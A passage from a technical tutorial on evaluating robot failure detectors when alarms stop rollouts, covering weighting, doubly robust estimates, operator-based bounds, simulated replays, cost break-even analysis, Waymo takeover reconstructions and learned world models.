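Normalising the weights removes the error that comes from letting through more or fewer rollouts than expected, but it introduces a slight bias in small samples. With the original 20% draw, raw weights would give a range of about 43% to 69% for the detection rate, compared with 48% to 68% for normalised weights. Scaling each row separately also fails if no rollout in a row continues. If each alarmed rollout has a 10% chance of continuing, the probability of this is 1.5% with 40 alarms and 35% with ten.

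### Adding a model of failure risk

Often the company knows something about the stopped rollouts too. If the gripper's sensor registered a slip before the alarm, failure was probably likelier. The **doubly robust estimator** combines such information with the weighted outcomes. Let m be a model's predicted chance that a flagged rollout would fail if left alone. Then

estimated true alarms = sum of [m + R × (Y − m) / p]

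The first term adds up the predictions for all flagged rollouts, including the stopped ones. The second measures how wrong the predictions were on the rollouts that continued, and uses that error to correct the total. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) builds its estimates from terms of this form.

Suppose 75 of the fleet's alarms follow a slip and 50 of these are true, while ten of the other 80 are true. The 20% draw happens to let 20 rollouts with a slip continue and only 11 without, and the company sees 13 failures in the first group and one in the second. Weighting gives an estimate of 14 × 5 = 70 true alarms, when there are actually 60. Normalising doesn't change the estimate, because the number of rollouts that continued, 31, is exactly the number expected.

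A model that predicts failure in two thirds of the slips and one eighth of the rest gives a total of 60 failures. Among the 31 rollouts that continued, it predicts about 14.7 failures, 0.7 more than occurred. The correction is therefore 5 × (−0.7), which lowers the estimate to about 56. Because the model uses a separate failure rate for slips, the excess of slips in the sample doesn't inflate the estimate of the detector's precision.

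A bad model does little harm if the draw was random, because the estimate is still correct on average. Suppose the model gives every flagged rollout a 90% chance of failing, or 139.5 failures in total. In the average draw, it predicts 27.9 failures among 31 rollouts, but only 12 occur. Multiplying the difference by five gives 79.5, and subtracting that from 139.5 leaves the correct total of 60. The estimate is noisier, though, with a standard deviation of about 18 true alarms, compared with 15 for raw weights, 12 for normalised weights and 10 for the model that uses slips.

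The name refers to studies where the analyst also has to estimate p. In those studies, the estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either the model of p or the model of failure risk is correct. If both are wrong, it is biased, but Rambachan and colleagues show that the extra error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so small errors in both have little effect.

The estimator also fails if it corrects the risk model using the same outcomes the model was trained on. A model that has memorised the 31 outcomes makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero however bad its other predictions are. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which trains the model on one part of the data and applies it to another. With only 31 outcomes, a model trained on recordings from before deployment is probably better.

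### Testing a threshold that wasn't in use

The same log can show how the detector would have performed at another threshold, but lowering and raising it are different problems.

If the company lowers the threshold, the new alarms fall on rollouts that ran to the end, so it can read their outcomes from the log without any random draw. Suppose a lower threshold would have flagged another 100 rollouts, catching 15 more failures and stopping 85 more good rollouts. To calculate the new detection rate, the company still needs to know how many of the original alarms were true. With the weighted estimate of 60 true alarms, detection rises to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 9.5%.

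With a higher threshold, some of the stopped rollouts would have continued, but the log doesn't contain their outcomes. It may not show which rollouts these are, either. If an arm stopped when its score reached 0.71, the score might have risen to 0.80 a few seconds later, or it might have fallen. Among rollouts with an alarm, only those that continued can provide both an outcome and a complete set of scores, so the software should keep recording scores after an alarm that doesn't stop the robot.

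Suppose 18 of the 31 rollouts later crossed the higher threshold, and 10 of these failed. Weighting by five gives 50 true alarms and 40 false ones. Two of the other 13 failed, which adds an estimated 10 missed failures. Detection falls from 60% to 50%, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2.1%, and precision rises to 56%. But the estimate of 10 new missed failures is based on two rollouts. If ten such failures occurred among the flagged rollouts, there was an 11% chance that none of them would be let through, and the higher threshold would then have appeared to miss no additional failures.

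Weighting also fixes the unfair test of a replacement detector described earlier. The replacement catches 10 of the 40 failures the old detector missed. If it also catches 10 of the 12 failures among the let-through rollouts, each with a weight of 5, it catches an estimated 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 out of 100 failures. Its detection rate appeared to be 25% on the completed, unflagged rollouts alone.

### When nothing was random

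Most companies reading this will already have months of logs in which every alarm stopped the robot. In those logs, p = 0 for every flagged rollout, so positivity fails above the threshold and weighting can't work. The doubly robust formula doesn't solve this, because with R = 0 for every flagged rollout it reduces to the sum of m, and the estimate then depends entirely on the risk model's predictions.

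Analysts can overlook the problem because software will produce weights anyway. Suppose an analyst leaves out the detector's score and estimates each rollout's chance of finishing from the task and the object. Of 100 rollouts with glass jars, the detector stopped 60, and four of the other 40 failed. The analyst gives each finished rollout a weight of 100/40 = 2.5, which gives an estimate of ten failures among all 100 rollouts and therefore six among the 60 that were stopped. Precision appears to be 10%, the same as the failure rate among the finished jar rollouts. The two rates must match because, by using these weights, the analyst assumes that the detector's alarms are unrelated to failure among jar rollouts.

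Weighting a log of decisions that weren't randomised normally requires that the recorded information explain any connection between the decision and the outcome, and that positivity hold. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) needs both conditions to get an exact answer. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) also assumes the first. A hard stop meets the first condition, because the decision depends only on the score, but it fails positivity completely.

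Operators who choose when to step in may, by contrast, let some of every kind of rollout continue. But they choose by watching the robot, and the log rarely records everything they saw, so it often lacks the information needed for weighting. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a case study on predicting neurological recovery. Whether anyone observes a patient's outcome depends on the same prognosis that the model is meant to support, and perhaps also on unrecorded factors at the bedside.

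Positivity can fail with human decisions too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. They suggest using the experts' prediction as the outcome where the experts almost always agree. In their experiments, they do this for cases with less than a 5% estimated chance of having an observed outcome.

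This is reasonable if the agreement comes from expertise. Every operator would stop an arm that was about to drive a jar into the bench, and they would nearly always be right. But a detector with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision on the same rollout, whether or not that decision is correct. It stops all 155 rollouts it flags, so none of them has any chance of finishing, and the method would label them all failures and report a precision of 100%.

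### Operators who differ

If the alarm only calls an operator, the company may have a useful source of variation, because some operators step in more often than others. A rollout that one operator interrupted might have run to the end under another.

Suppose the software sends each of the fleet's 155 alarms to one of three operators at random.

| Operator | Alarms | Stepped in | Let continue | Failed after continuing | Lowest possible precision | Highest possible precision |
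|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 11 | 22% | 42% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 4% | 64% |
| C | 55 | 22 | 33 | 15 | 27% | 67% |

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced **contraction**, a method for bail decisions, where judges differ in how many defendants they release. It starts with the most lenient decision-maker, here operator A. Suppose the company is considering a rule that stops the 20 highest-scoring of every 50 flagged rollouts. A stopped ten of 50, so the analyst removes the ten highest-scoring of the 40 that A let continue and counts the failures among the remaining 30. If five failed, an estimated 5 in 50, or 10%, of flagged rollouts would fail under the new rule.

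The calculation assumes that the rule would also have stopped the ten rollouts that A stopped. If the rule would have let some of them continue, the count omits any failures among those. Contraction also can't test a rule more lenient than A or show how many of A's ten would have failed. It therefore estimates how many failures a rule lets through, which is useful for comparing rules, but it doesn't give the detector's precision.

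An **instrumental variable** is something that affects whether we see an outcome but has no other connection with that outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as one. It has to meet these conditions:

- Operators must differ in how often they step in, even on similar rollouts.
- Who gets an alarm must be unrelated to how the rollout would end.
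- Operators must affect what the company sees only by stepping in or not.

The last two columns of the table show the resulting bounds. Operator A saw 11 failures in 50 alarms, and anywhere from none to all ten of the interrupted rollouts could also have failed, so precision lies between 11/50 (22%) and 21/50 (42%). The same reasoning gives a range for each operator. Since random assignment gives all three operators the same mix of alarms, the true precision must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 27% to 42%. The detection rate is then between 51% and 62%.

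These limits don't include sampling error, which is large with about 50 alarms per operator. C's lower limit of 27% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also derive a condition that allows a single answer. With two operators, the formula divides the difference in observed failures by the difference in rollouts let through. Of all flagged rollouts, operator A let through 80% and saw 22% fail, while operator B let through 40% and saw 4% fail. Per 100 alarms, A let through 40 more rollouts than B and saw 18 more failures, so the estimate is (22 − 4) / (80 − 40) = 45%.

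Applying that 45% to every alarm requires the strong assumption that no unrecorded feature is linked both to how much operators differ and to the chance of failure. The assumption would hold if the log contained everything relevant to failure, or if all operators responded to the unrecorded features in the same way and differed only by a fixed amount. The estimate can be badly wrong otherwise. For A and C, the formula gives (22 − 27.3) / (80 − 60), or minus 26%, which is impossible. Small samples can produce such results by chance, but in this example C also has poor judgment, since only six of C's 22 interventions prevented a failure, compared with eight of A's ten.

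*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a similar example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The most accurate judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, or 59% overall. The least accurate finds 55% and 45% liable, or 51% overall. The first judge finds more people liable overall, but a careful person is nine times as likely to be found liable by the second. Many methods that compare decision-makers require the stricter one to be stricter on every kind of case, a condition called monotonicity. The ranges in the table don't require monotonicity, which Rambachan and colleagues consider particularly unlikely when the variation in strictness comes from randomly assigned people.

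Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 approved home-loan applications whose repayment they knew. They assigned the applications at random to ten simulated bank officers and hid the outcomes of the ones the officers rejected. Weighting based on the recorded features produced classifiers about as accurate as those trained with no correction. Classifiers that used the ranges did better than those using the single answer, even where the assumption behind the single answer held. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate. The test measured the accuracy of newly trained classifiers and used truly random assignment, so it doesn't show how well the ranges would work in a fleet with shifts.

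Shifts are the most obvious way a robot deployment can break the conditions. If B works nights, when the fleet packs glass jars, B's alarms differ from A's for reasons unrelated to B. The company might also send difficult cells to its best operator. An operator can affect the outcome without stepping in, such as by steadying the tray while the arm continues. And if the alarm stops the arm before anyone arrives, no operator sees any outcomes, so comparing operators is useless.

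### Threshold changes and outages

A company that has changed its threshold can compare the two periods, but this provides outcomes only for rollouts whose highest score fell between the two thresholds. Suppose the company stopped the robot at a score of 0.80 in March and 0.70 in April. In March, 150 rollouts passed 0.70. Sixty of them never reached 0.80 and ran to the end, and nine of those failed. The other 90 were stopped at 0.80, so their outcomes are unknown. If April's rollouts are similar, between 6% (9/150) and 66% (99/150) of April's alarms are true.

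The comparison assumes that nothing else affecting failures changed between March and April. But companies often change a threshold because something else has changed. If a run of broken jars in late March prompted the lower threshold, April's alarms may be true more often than you would expect from March's data. Retraining the policy or the detector at the same time would also spoil the comparison. The comparison would be much safer if the company had lowered the threshold in randomly chosen cells and left it unchanged in the others during the same weeks.

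Rambachan and colleagues list other timing-based instruments, including the day or shift when a patient arrives at a hospital and the dates when US states changed banking rules. For each instrument, the timing must be unrelated to how risky the cases are.

An alarm outage can be more informative. If the stop command fails for a weekend but the detector keeps recording scores, every flagged rollout runs to the end, as in a silent trial. If the scores weren't recorded, the company may be able to compute them afterwards from saved camera images. Using this data assumes that the cause of the outage didn't affect the robot's chance of failing. An overloaded computer can delay both the alarm and the policy's movements, and a broken camera can affect both the detector and the robot. Operators who know that the alarms are off may also slow the arm down or postpone fragile work until Monday. Even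 when the assumption holds, a weekend provides little data. At the fleet's rate, two days produce about ten alarms, which gives a margin of error on precision of about 30 percentage points.

### The correction for medical tests

Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors often confirm a quick test with a more invasive one, but only in some patients, usually those whose quick test was positive. Calculating the quick test's accuracy from only the confirmed patients gives the wrong result. The Begg–Greenes correction, which Arifin and Yusof explain, is a standard remedy.

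It takes the share of confirmed positives who have the disease and applies it to all positives, then does the same for negatives. For a test with n₁ positive results, suppose s₁ confirmed patients have the disease and r₁ don't. The estimated number of true positives is n₁ × s₁ / (s₁ + r₁). With the corresponding numbers for negatives,

sensitivity = n₁s₁/(s₁ + r₁) ÷ [n₁s₁/(s₁ + r₁) + n₀s₀/(s₀ + r₀)]

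Sensitivity is the medical term for the detection rate. Arifin and Yusof apply the formula to a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Doctors checked the result in 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan, but in only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Among the checked patients, the scan caught 195 of 200 cases of disease, or 97.5%. The corrected sensitivity is 81.9%, because the five missed cases represent many more among the unchecked negatives.

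The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those with the disease are as likely to have their status confirmed as those without it. Arifin and Yusof also apply a method without this assumption, and the estimated sensitivity drops to 71.2%. The same patient data can therefore give estimates more than ten points apart, and choosing between them requires more information.

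With a random draw, the correction works well for the fleet, giving 155 × 12/31 = 60 true alarms, the same as normalised weights. But when every alarm stops the robot, s₁ and r₁ are both zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. The fleet has then confirmed every negative result but no positive ones, and adding more unflagged rollouts doesn't help. Doctors confirm positives more often than negatives, so their formula can usually rely on confirmed positives, which the fleet lacks.

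The tutorial also mentions a Bayesian method for studies that confirm none of their negative results. It compensates for the missing confirmations by estimating how common the disease is. A fleet could try using a failure rate from before deployment in the same way, but that rate may be imprecise or out of date, as the earlier trial with 200 rollouts showed.

### Limiting how different the unseen rollouts can be

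If nothing was randomised and the comparisons above aren't credible, a company can assume a limit on how much the interrupted rollouts differ from the ones that continued, and calculate the range of accuracy that limit allows. Rambachan and colleagues developed a general method for this. In its simplest form, the analyst assumes, for example, that interrupted rollouts would have failed between one and two times as often as continued rollouts with the same recorded features.

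In the fleet with three operators, 93 flagged rollouts continued, and 28 of them (30%) failed. The operators interrupted the other 62 flagged rollouts. The table shows the results for different ratios of the failure rate these 62 would have had, if left alone, to that 30%.

| Ratio | True alarms | Precision | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 24% | 48% | 6.1% |
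| 1 | 47 | 30% | 54% | 5.7% |
| 1.5 | 56 | 36% | 58% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 65 | 42% | 62% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 84 | 54% | 68% | 3.8% |

A ratio of 1 means that operators choose no better than chance. If the company believes that operators do at least as well as chance, and that interrupted rollouts would fail at most twice as often as the others, the detection rate is between 54% and 62%. Readers who find a ratio of 3 plausible can use that row instead.

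The calculation can also start from a claimed detection rate and find what would have to be true for the claim to hold. A supplier's claim of at least 60% holds for these rollouts only if the interrupted ones would have failed at least 1.7 times as often as the rest. Rambachan and colleagues used a similar approach for personal loans at an Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear, and left readers to judge whether differences that large were plausible.

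The method can also use a proxy outcome, which is available for every case and related to the missing one. Suppose the slip sensor's reading matches the final result in 80% of the rollouts that continued, and it registered a slip in half of the 62 interrupted ones. If the sensor is equally reliable for the interrupted rollouts, between 30% and 70% of them would have failed, which gives 47 to 71 true alarms and a detection rate of 54% to 64%. That assumption may not hold, because operators may step in when the sensor is misleading.

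All these versions require some observed outcomes at every combination of recorded features. If the score is one of those features and the robot always stops when it is above the threshold, no outcomes are observed there, so there is no failure rate to multiply by a ratio.

The company can instead compare flagged rollouts with those just below the threshold. In the earlier example, 15 of the 100 highest-scoring unflagged rollouts failed. If failure doesn't become less likely as the score rises, at least 15% of the flagged rollouts would also fail if left alone. That gives at least about 23 true alarms and a detection rate of at least 37%. Without that assumption, both could be zero. Allowing for chance, the failure rate just below the threshold could be as low as 8%, which would lower the minimum detection rate to about 24%. The assumption can fail if the highest scores often come from something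 harmless, such as a reflection in the camera. The log can't rule this out because every alarm stops the arm.

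## Reconstructing what would have happened

An analyst can try to recreate the moment of the alarm and let the robot carry on, instead of assuming how stopped rollouts compare with the others. In a simulator, the recreation can be exact. For a physical robot, the analyst can build a simulation from the recorded data, use a learned model to predict what the cameras would have shown, set up the scene again on a bench, or ask people to judge the recording. Any of these methods can give the wrong outcome, but the analyst can estimate roughly how often by checking them against a few flagged rollouts that actually continued.

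### Continuing from a saved state

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built RESCUE to do this in simulation. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two policies that follow written instructions, on manipulation tasks from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. They first ran each of the 1,562 rollouts to its end without interruption, and 262 failed.

During each rollout, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, whenever the policy was about to plan its next movements. It later loaded saved states and ran new branches of the simulation from them. In some branches the policy continued, and in others the robot first carried out a scripted recovery. The experiment used 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states.

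Because a robot left alone succeeds only with some probability, the researchers ran four or sixteen branches for each option, each with slight noise in the arm's commands and only the time that the original rollout had left. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. If k of K branches succeeded, the estimate was the 25th percentile of a Beta(k + ½, K − k + ½) distribution, which describes the plausible success rates given that result. With sixteen branches, at least ten had to succeed for the state to count as recoverable.

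The reconstruction depends on the restored state being the same as the original. To check this, the researchers replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random seeds, and all 3,000 reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. In a separate test without added noise, they found that the restored policy wasn't receiving the same observations as before on the sensor-noise tasks. They fixed this and reran the affected branches. Checks of such a replay should therefore compare the policy's observations as well as the arm's movements.

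OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of its 481 rollouts on LIBERO-Plus. Of these failures, 14 contained a recoverable moment if the policy continued, and 34 did if the robot could use the better of the two options. The other 32 had no recoverable moment under either option. In the 52 failures with no recoverable moment under continuation, an alarm would probably have been true whenever it came.

Among the 14, the last recoverable moment typically came at step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped the object, that moment was typically 34 steps before the drop, so a detector that waits for a visible drop is usually too late for the policy to recover by itself. With the scripted recovery, the last recoverable moment typically came at step 64, but the script didn't always help. When the researchers weakened the policy with strong noise, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by letting the policy continue and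 only 41 by using the script.

The time limit also affects which failures count as recoverable. In an additional test with π0.5, the researchers gave each branch a new time allowance instead of the time remaining, and 29 of 55 failures changed between recoverable and not recoverable. That test predates the sensor-noise correction, so the exact number may be off, but a company should still fix its time limit before it reconstructs anything.

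The fleet can't restore states this way, because its log doesn't contain the complete state of a real workbench. Someone would have to estimate where the block sat between the fingers, how slippery it was and how hard the gripper pressed. They could test the reconstruction by rebuilding rollouts that ran to the end and comparing the rebuilt outcomes with the real ones.

### Whether stopping was worthwhile

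Deciding whether the robot should have stopped takes more than knowing that the rollout would have failed. An alarm at step 215 of a rollout that would have timed out at step 220 is a true alarm, but stopping saves only five steps. A false alarm can require a reset and a whole new attempt.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work out how many false alarms a detector can afford. They measure all costs in resets, so a reset costs 1, and each step costs c, chosen so that a typical successful rollout costs 0.1. In their model, a robot that fails has to be reset and start again anyway. Stopping it early saves only the remaining steps. Per rollout, the average saving is

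p × d × c × (T_f − t_d)

where p is the share of rollouts that would fail, d is the detection rate, T_f is the length of a failed rollout and t_d is the average step at which a true alarm comes.

A false alarm costs a reset plus C, the expected cost of completing the task from a new start, minus the steps the stopped rollout no longer has to run. If f is the false-alarm rate, t_fa the average step of a false alarm and T_s the length those good rollouts would have had, the average loss is

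(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)]

Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)]

At the break-even point, a new start costs the same with or without the detector, so we can set C to the cost when nobody intervenes. The table applies the formula to a simple detector that raises an alarm when the gripper has moved no more than a centimetre between planning points for some time.

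| LIBERO-Plus rollouts | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would fail (p) | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Detection rate (d) | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Steps saved by a true alarm (T_f − t_d) | 87.0 | 90.7 |
| Cost of one step (c) | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| Saving from a true alarm, in resets | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Cost of a false alarm, in resets | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate (f*) | 1.01% | 0.45% |
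| Measured false-alarm rate (f) | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, p/(1 − p) is 0.159, so f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24, or about 1%. Both the 5% target and the measured 7.25% were therefore far too high. Using the detector added 0.0835 resets per completed task compared with never stopping the robot.

Equivalently, stopping has a net benefit when alarm precision exceeds b / (a + b), where a is the benefit of stopping on a true alarm and b is the harm of stopping on a false one. For OpenVLA-OFT, this threshold is 1.24 / (0.090 + 1.24), or 93%, but the detector's precision was about 66%.

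The fleet's detector is less precise than the one in the simulation, but it also needs much less precision to be worth using, because the fleet's failures make a mess. By the earlier figures, cleaning up a failure takes ten minutes and resetting after a stop takes two, so a true alarm saves eight minutes and a false alarm wastes two, if we ignore the time for the repeated attempt. Stopping saves time overall when precision is above 20%, and the fleet's hidden precision is 38.7%. False alarms would have to reach 240 a month to cancel out the time saved, and the fleet has 95.

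Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say that the break-even rate can be calculated from ordinary execution logs, which is true of their logs because every rollout ran to the end. When every alarm stops the robot, the company first has to estimate p, d and f with one of the methods in this section or the previous two.

It also can't rely on the target false-alarm rate. Another detector in the study, modelled on an earlier method called SAFE, was a classifier that used the policy's internal activity as input. It ranked failures well, but with a threshold tuned for 5% false alarms, its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% on held-out rollouts. Using it required about half a reset more per completed task than using no detector.

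None of the tested detectors clearly reduced costs on the two main sets of rollouts. Sending alarms to the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 but did not reliably turn it into a saving. When the researchers chose each threshold to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of detector and response raised no alarms on the test rollouts. On a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time, the SAFE-style classifier did save about 0.04 resets per task in its best test.

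These results come entirely from simulation. All 262 failures were timeouts, so they involved no breakage or cleanup, and the researchers assumed the costs. Using the progress detector remained a net loss when a typical successful rollout cost anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, but they didn't test what happens if a failure damages something. Timeouts also inflate detectors' scores in ordinary accuracy tests. Every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored the progress detector on only an early part of each rollout, its AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

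### Rescues and disruptions

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also restores saved simulator states, but only from the moment of the first alarm. Its detector predicts how the scene should change if the planned movements work, and compares the prediction with what the cameras show. After an alarm, the robot keeps moving while the policy rewrites the rest of the plan.

In one experiment, researchers disturbed 1,080 rollouts of household tasks, for example by moving an object or knocking the robot's base. The detector's score crossed its threshold in all of them. From each crossing, the researchers ran the original plan and several kinds of repair, using the same random numbers. The rescue rate is the share of rollouts failing under the original plan that succeed with the repair. The harm rate is the share of rollouts succeeding under the original plan that fail with the repair. The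 best repair had a rescue rate of 16.9% and a harm rate of 2.8%.

They also found a deadline for each disturbed rollout, after which none of their repairs could restore success, and counted an alarm as timely only if the new movements could start before that deadline. The detector raised a timely alarm on 77.9% of disturbed failures and a false alarm on 4.8% of undisturbed successes. A better repair would move the deadline, so the 77.9% depends on the repairs as well as the detector. As in RESCUE, all the evidence comes from simulation. They also ran the original plan only once from each saved moment, so some borderline cases may be labelled failures by chance.

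Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied the same trade-off with language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks such as looking up answers in several steps. A second model predicted failure and then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without it. If p is the failure rate without interventions, r the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures, then

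change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive when p > d / (r + d). For the repair that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested, d / (r + d) is 2.8 / (16.9 + 2.8), or 14%. Since both rates are measured after an alarm, the repair increases the number of successes whenever the alarms have a precision above 14%.

The failure predictor had an AUC of 0.94, but its interventions cut one agent's success rate on a set of questions from 64% to 38%. Another agent's success rate stayed at 70% with the same kind of intervention. Even a perfect predictor, which intervened only on tasks that would otherwise fail, would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points.

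Vasudev and colleagues suggest running a small pilot before turning interventions on. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, with r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%. These values of r and d give a break-even failure rate of 82%, which is below the observed rate, so they expected a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The prediction was right, but the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks per run, so the estimate of d is based on very few cases.

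Comparing separate runs also confuses the effect of an intervention with chance. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would appear to have r = 50% and d = 50% even if the intervention did nothing. The two effects cancel in the overall success rate, which remains correct, but r and d can't be applied to a setting with a different failure rate. Branching repeatedly from the same state avoids this problem.

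*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on programs that write code, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions over the same number of attempts. For a robot, if an alarm leads to a reset and a second try, the robot without the detector should also get a second try.

### When human drivers take over

Self-driving cars had this problem years before robot arms did. During testing, a trained person sat behind the wheel of each Waymo car and could take over from the software. After a takeover, no one could observe whether the car would have crashed without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

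The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all in 2019 with a driver on board, plus 65,000 miles without one. The report counts 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The cars actually had 20 contacts, but the simulation showed that two of them would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, so the report counts those two as simulated. Leaving out the simulations would have removed more than half of the contacts, including five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag.

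For each takeover, Waymo first simulated its own car. It gave the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. Waymo used the version that had been running at the time, since a newer one might have learned from the same incident.

The simulation then checked whether the car's new path crossed the recorded paths of other road users. A crossing doesn't prove that they would have collided. In Schwall and colleagues' example, the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver takes over and keeps the car moving. The car behind never had to brake, so its recorded path runs into the slower simulated car. If the car ahead had really slowed, the driver behind would probably have braked.

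Waymo therefore replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person reacts to danger. The model included a reaction time and limits on braking and steering, with different versions for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. It calculated a single reaction for each case, which is simple but can miss rare outcomes. If 100 takeovers each had a 5% chance of leading to a contact, about five contacts would be expected, but a model that always produces the most likely reaction would predict none.

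Waymo also used the reaction model only when the first simulation showed an overlap, so the model could remove a collision but couldn't add one where the recorded paths had missed each other. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulation missed.

The choice of reaction model can determine whether a takeover appears necessary. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) copied a simulated traffic scene and made the front car brake in the copy, while a standard driver model controlled the car behind. With the default settings there were no collisions, because the modelled driver always kept a very large gap. The researchers had to vary the settings from timid to aggressive to get realistic risks. An analyst who used the default settings to judge takeovers would conclude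 that almost all of them were unnecessary.

More than 99.9% of Waymo's takeovers led to no contact when simulated as if the driver hadn't taken over. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so this doesn't mean the drivers were overcautious. But counting each takeover as a prevented crash would greatly overstate how many crashes the drivers prevented.

Waymo has since gathered far more evidence that needs no such reconstruction, because its cars drove with no human driver to take over and their crashes can be counted directly. IIHS, a US road-safety institute, cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars drove 20.9 million miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2024, up from 74,000 in 2020, and another 18.5 million in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Simulation is still useful for rare events such as fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes between human-driven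 cars and other road users in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software replacing the human drivers.

A robot arm working alone is easier to simulate in one respect, because there is nobody around it to react to what they expect it to do. People working nearby may steady a tray or move out of the way, so the analyst again needs a model of their behaviour.

### Learned world models

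A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. It can generate a video of how the rollout might have continued from the last image before a stop. This requires no friction measurements or hand-built simulation, so several research groups now use world models to test policies without running the real robot.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) judges such a model by how well it agrees with real policy outcomes, especially success rates and rankings. *WorldEval* (2025) trained one on 1,400 real robot recordings and found that its results correlated strongly with real performance. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies, each on the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.983. GPT-5 judged the generated videos.

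That result is impressive but not quite what a fleet needs. A correlation shows whether better policies get better scores, and it would still be 1 if every predicted success rate were 20 points too high. A predicted success rate can also be correct even when predictions for individual rollouts are wrong. In that test, the world model also received the full sequence of movements the policy had produced for the session. After a stop, no such sequence exists, so the policy would have to choose each movement from an image the model had generated, and errors could build up.

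Other tests show that the errors can go in either direction:

- In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), world models that hadn't been adapted to the robot's own data tended to underestimate how well the policies did.
- In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made the tasks look easier than they were, although the comparison used only five real rollouts per task and policy.
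- *Physical Canvas* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.602 across four tasks, which rose to 0.885 when training also used information about the state of the scene. On a Rubik's Cube task the model was already nearly as good as it could be, while a test-tube task improved a great deal.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reports the most relevant result for failure detectors. Standard world models often showed a robot completing the task after a failed grasp, and they consistently overestimated the success rate when the true rate was low. Retraining the model to follow the robot's movements more faithfully reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The correct outcomes came from a conventional simulator, so the error on physical robots may differ.

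A detector is meant to flag failed grasps. If the generated video shows the gripper holding a block that would really have fallen, a true alarm looks false. A world model can therefore predict a policy's overall success rate well and still underestimate the detector's precision. To check for this error, a company would have to start the model from moments when an alarm went off and compare its predictions with rollouts in which the robot kept going after the alarm.

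### Setting up the scene again

A company can also put the block back in the gripper and run the real policy from there. The rerun uses the real arm, cameras and friction, and the company can repeat it in a padded cell with a dummy object. Shangguan and colleagues did something similar, repeating a movement on a physical arm and triggering the emergency stop at different times.

The arm's joint angles are easy to restore from the log, but the block's exact position between the fingers and the pressure on it are harder. If the alarm came while the arm was moving, the company also has to reproduce its speed. It can start from an earlier moment when the arm was still and replay the recorded commands up to the alarm, but the block may not slip the same way. Someone has to decide beforehand how closely the scene must match, because otherwise the team may keep only the repetitions that confirm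 what it expects.

Policies may also have an internal state, such as a partly completed plan. If the software restarts the policy without that state, the robot may try a new grasp that it wouldn't have tried in the original rollout.

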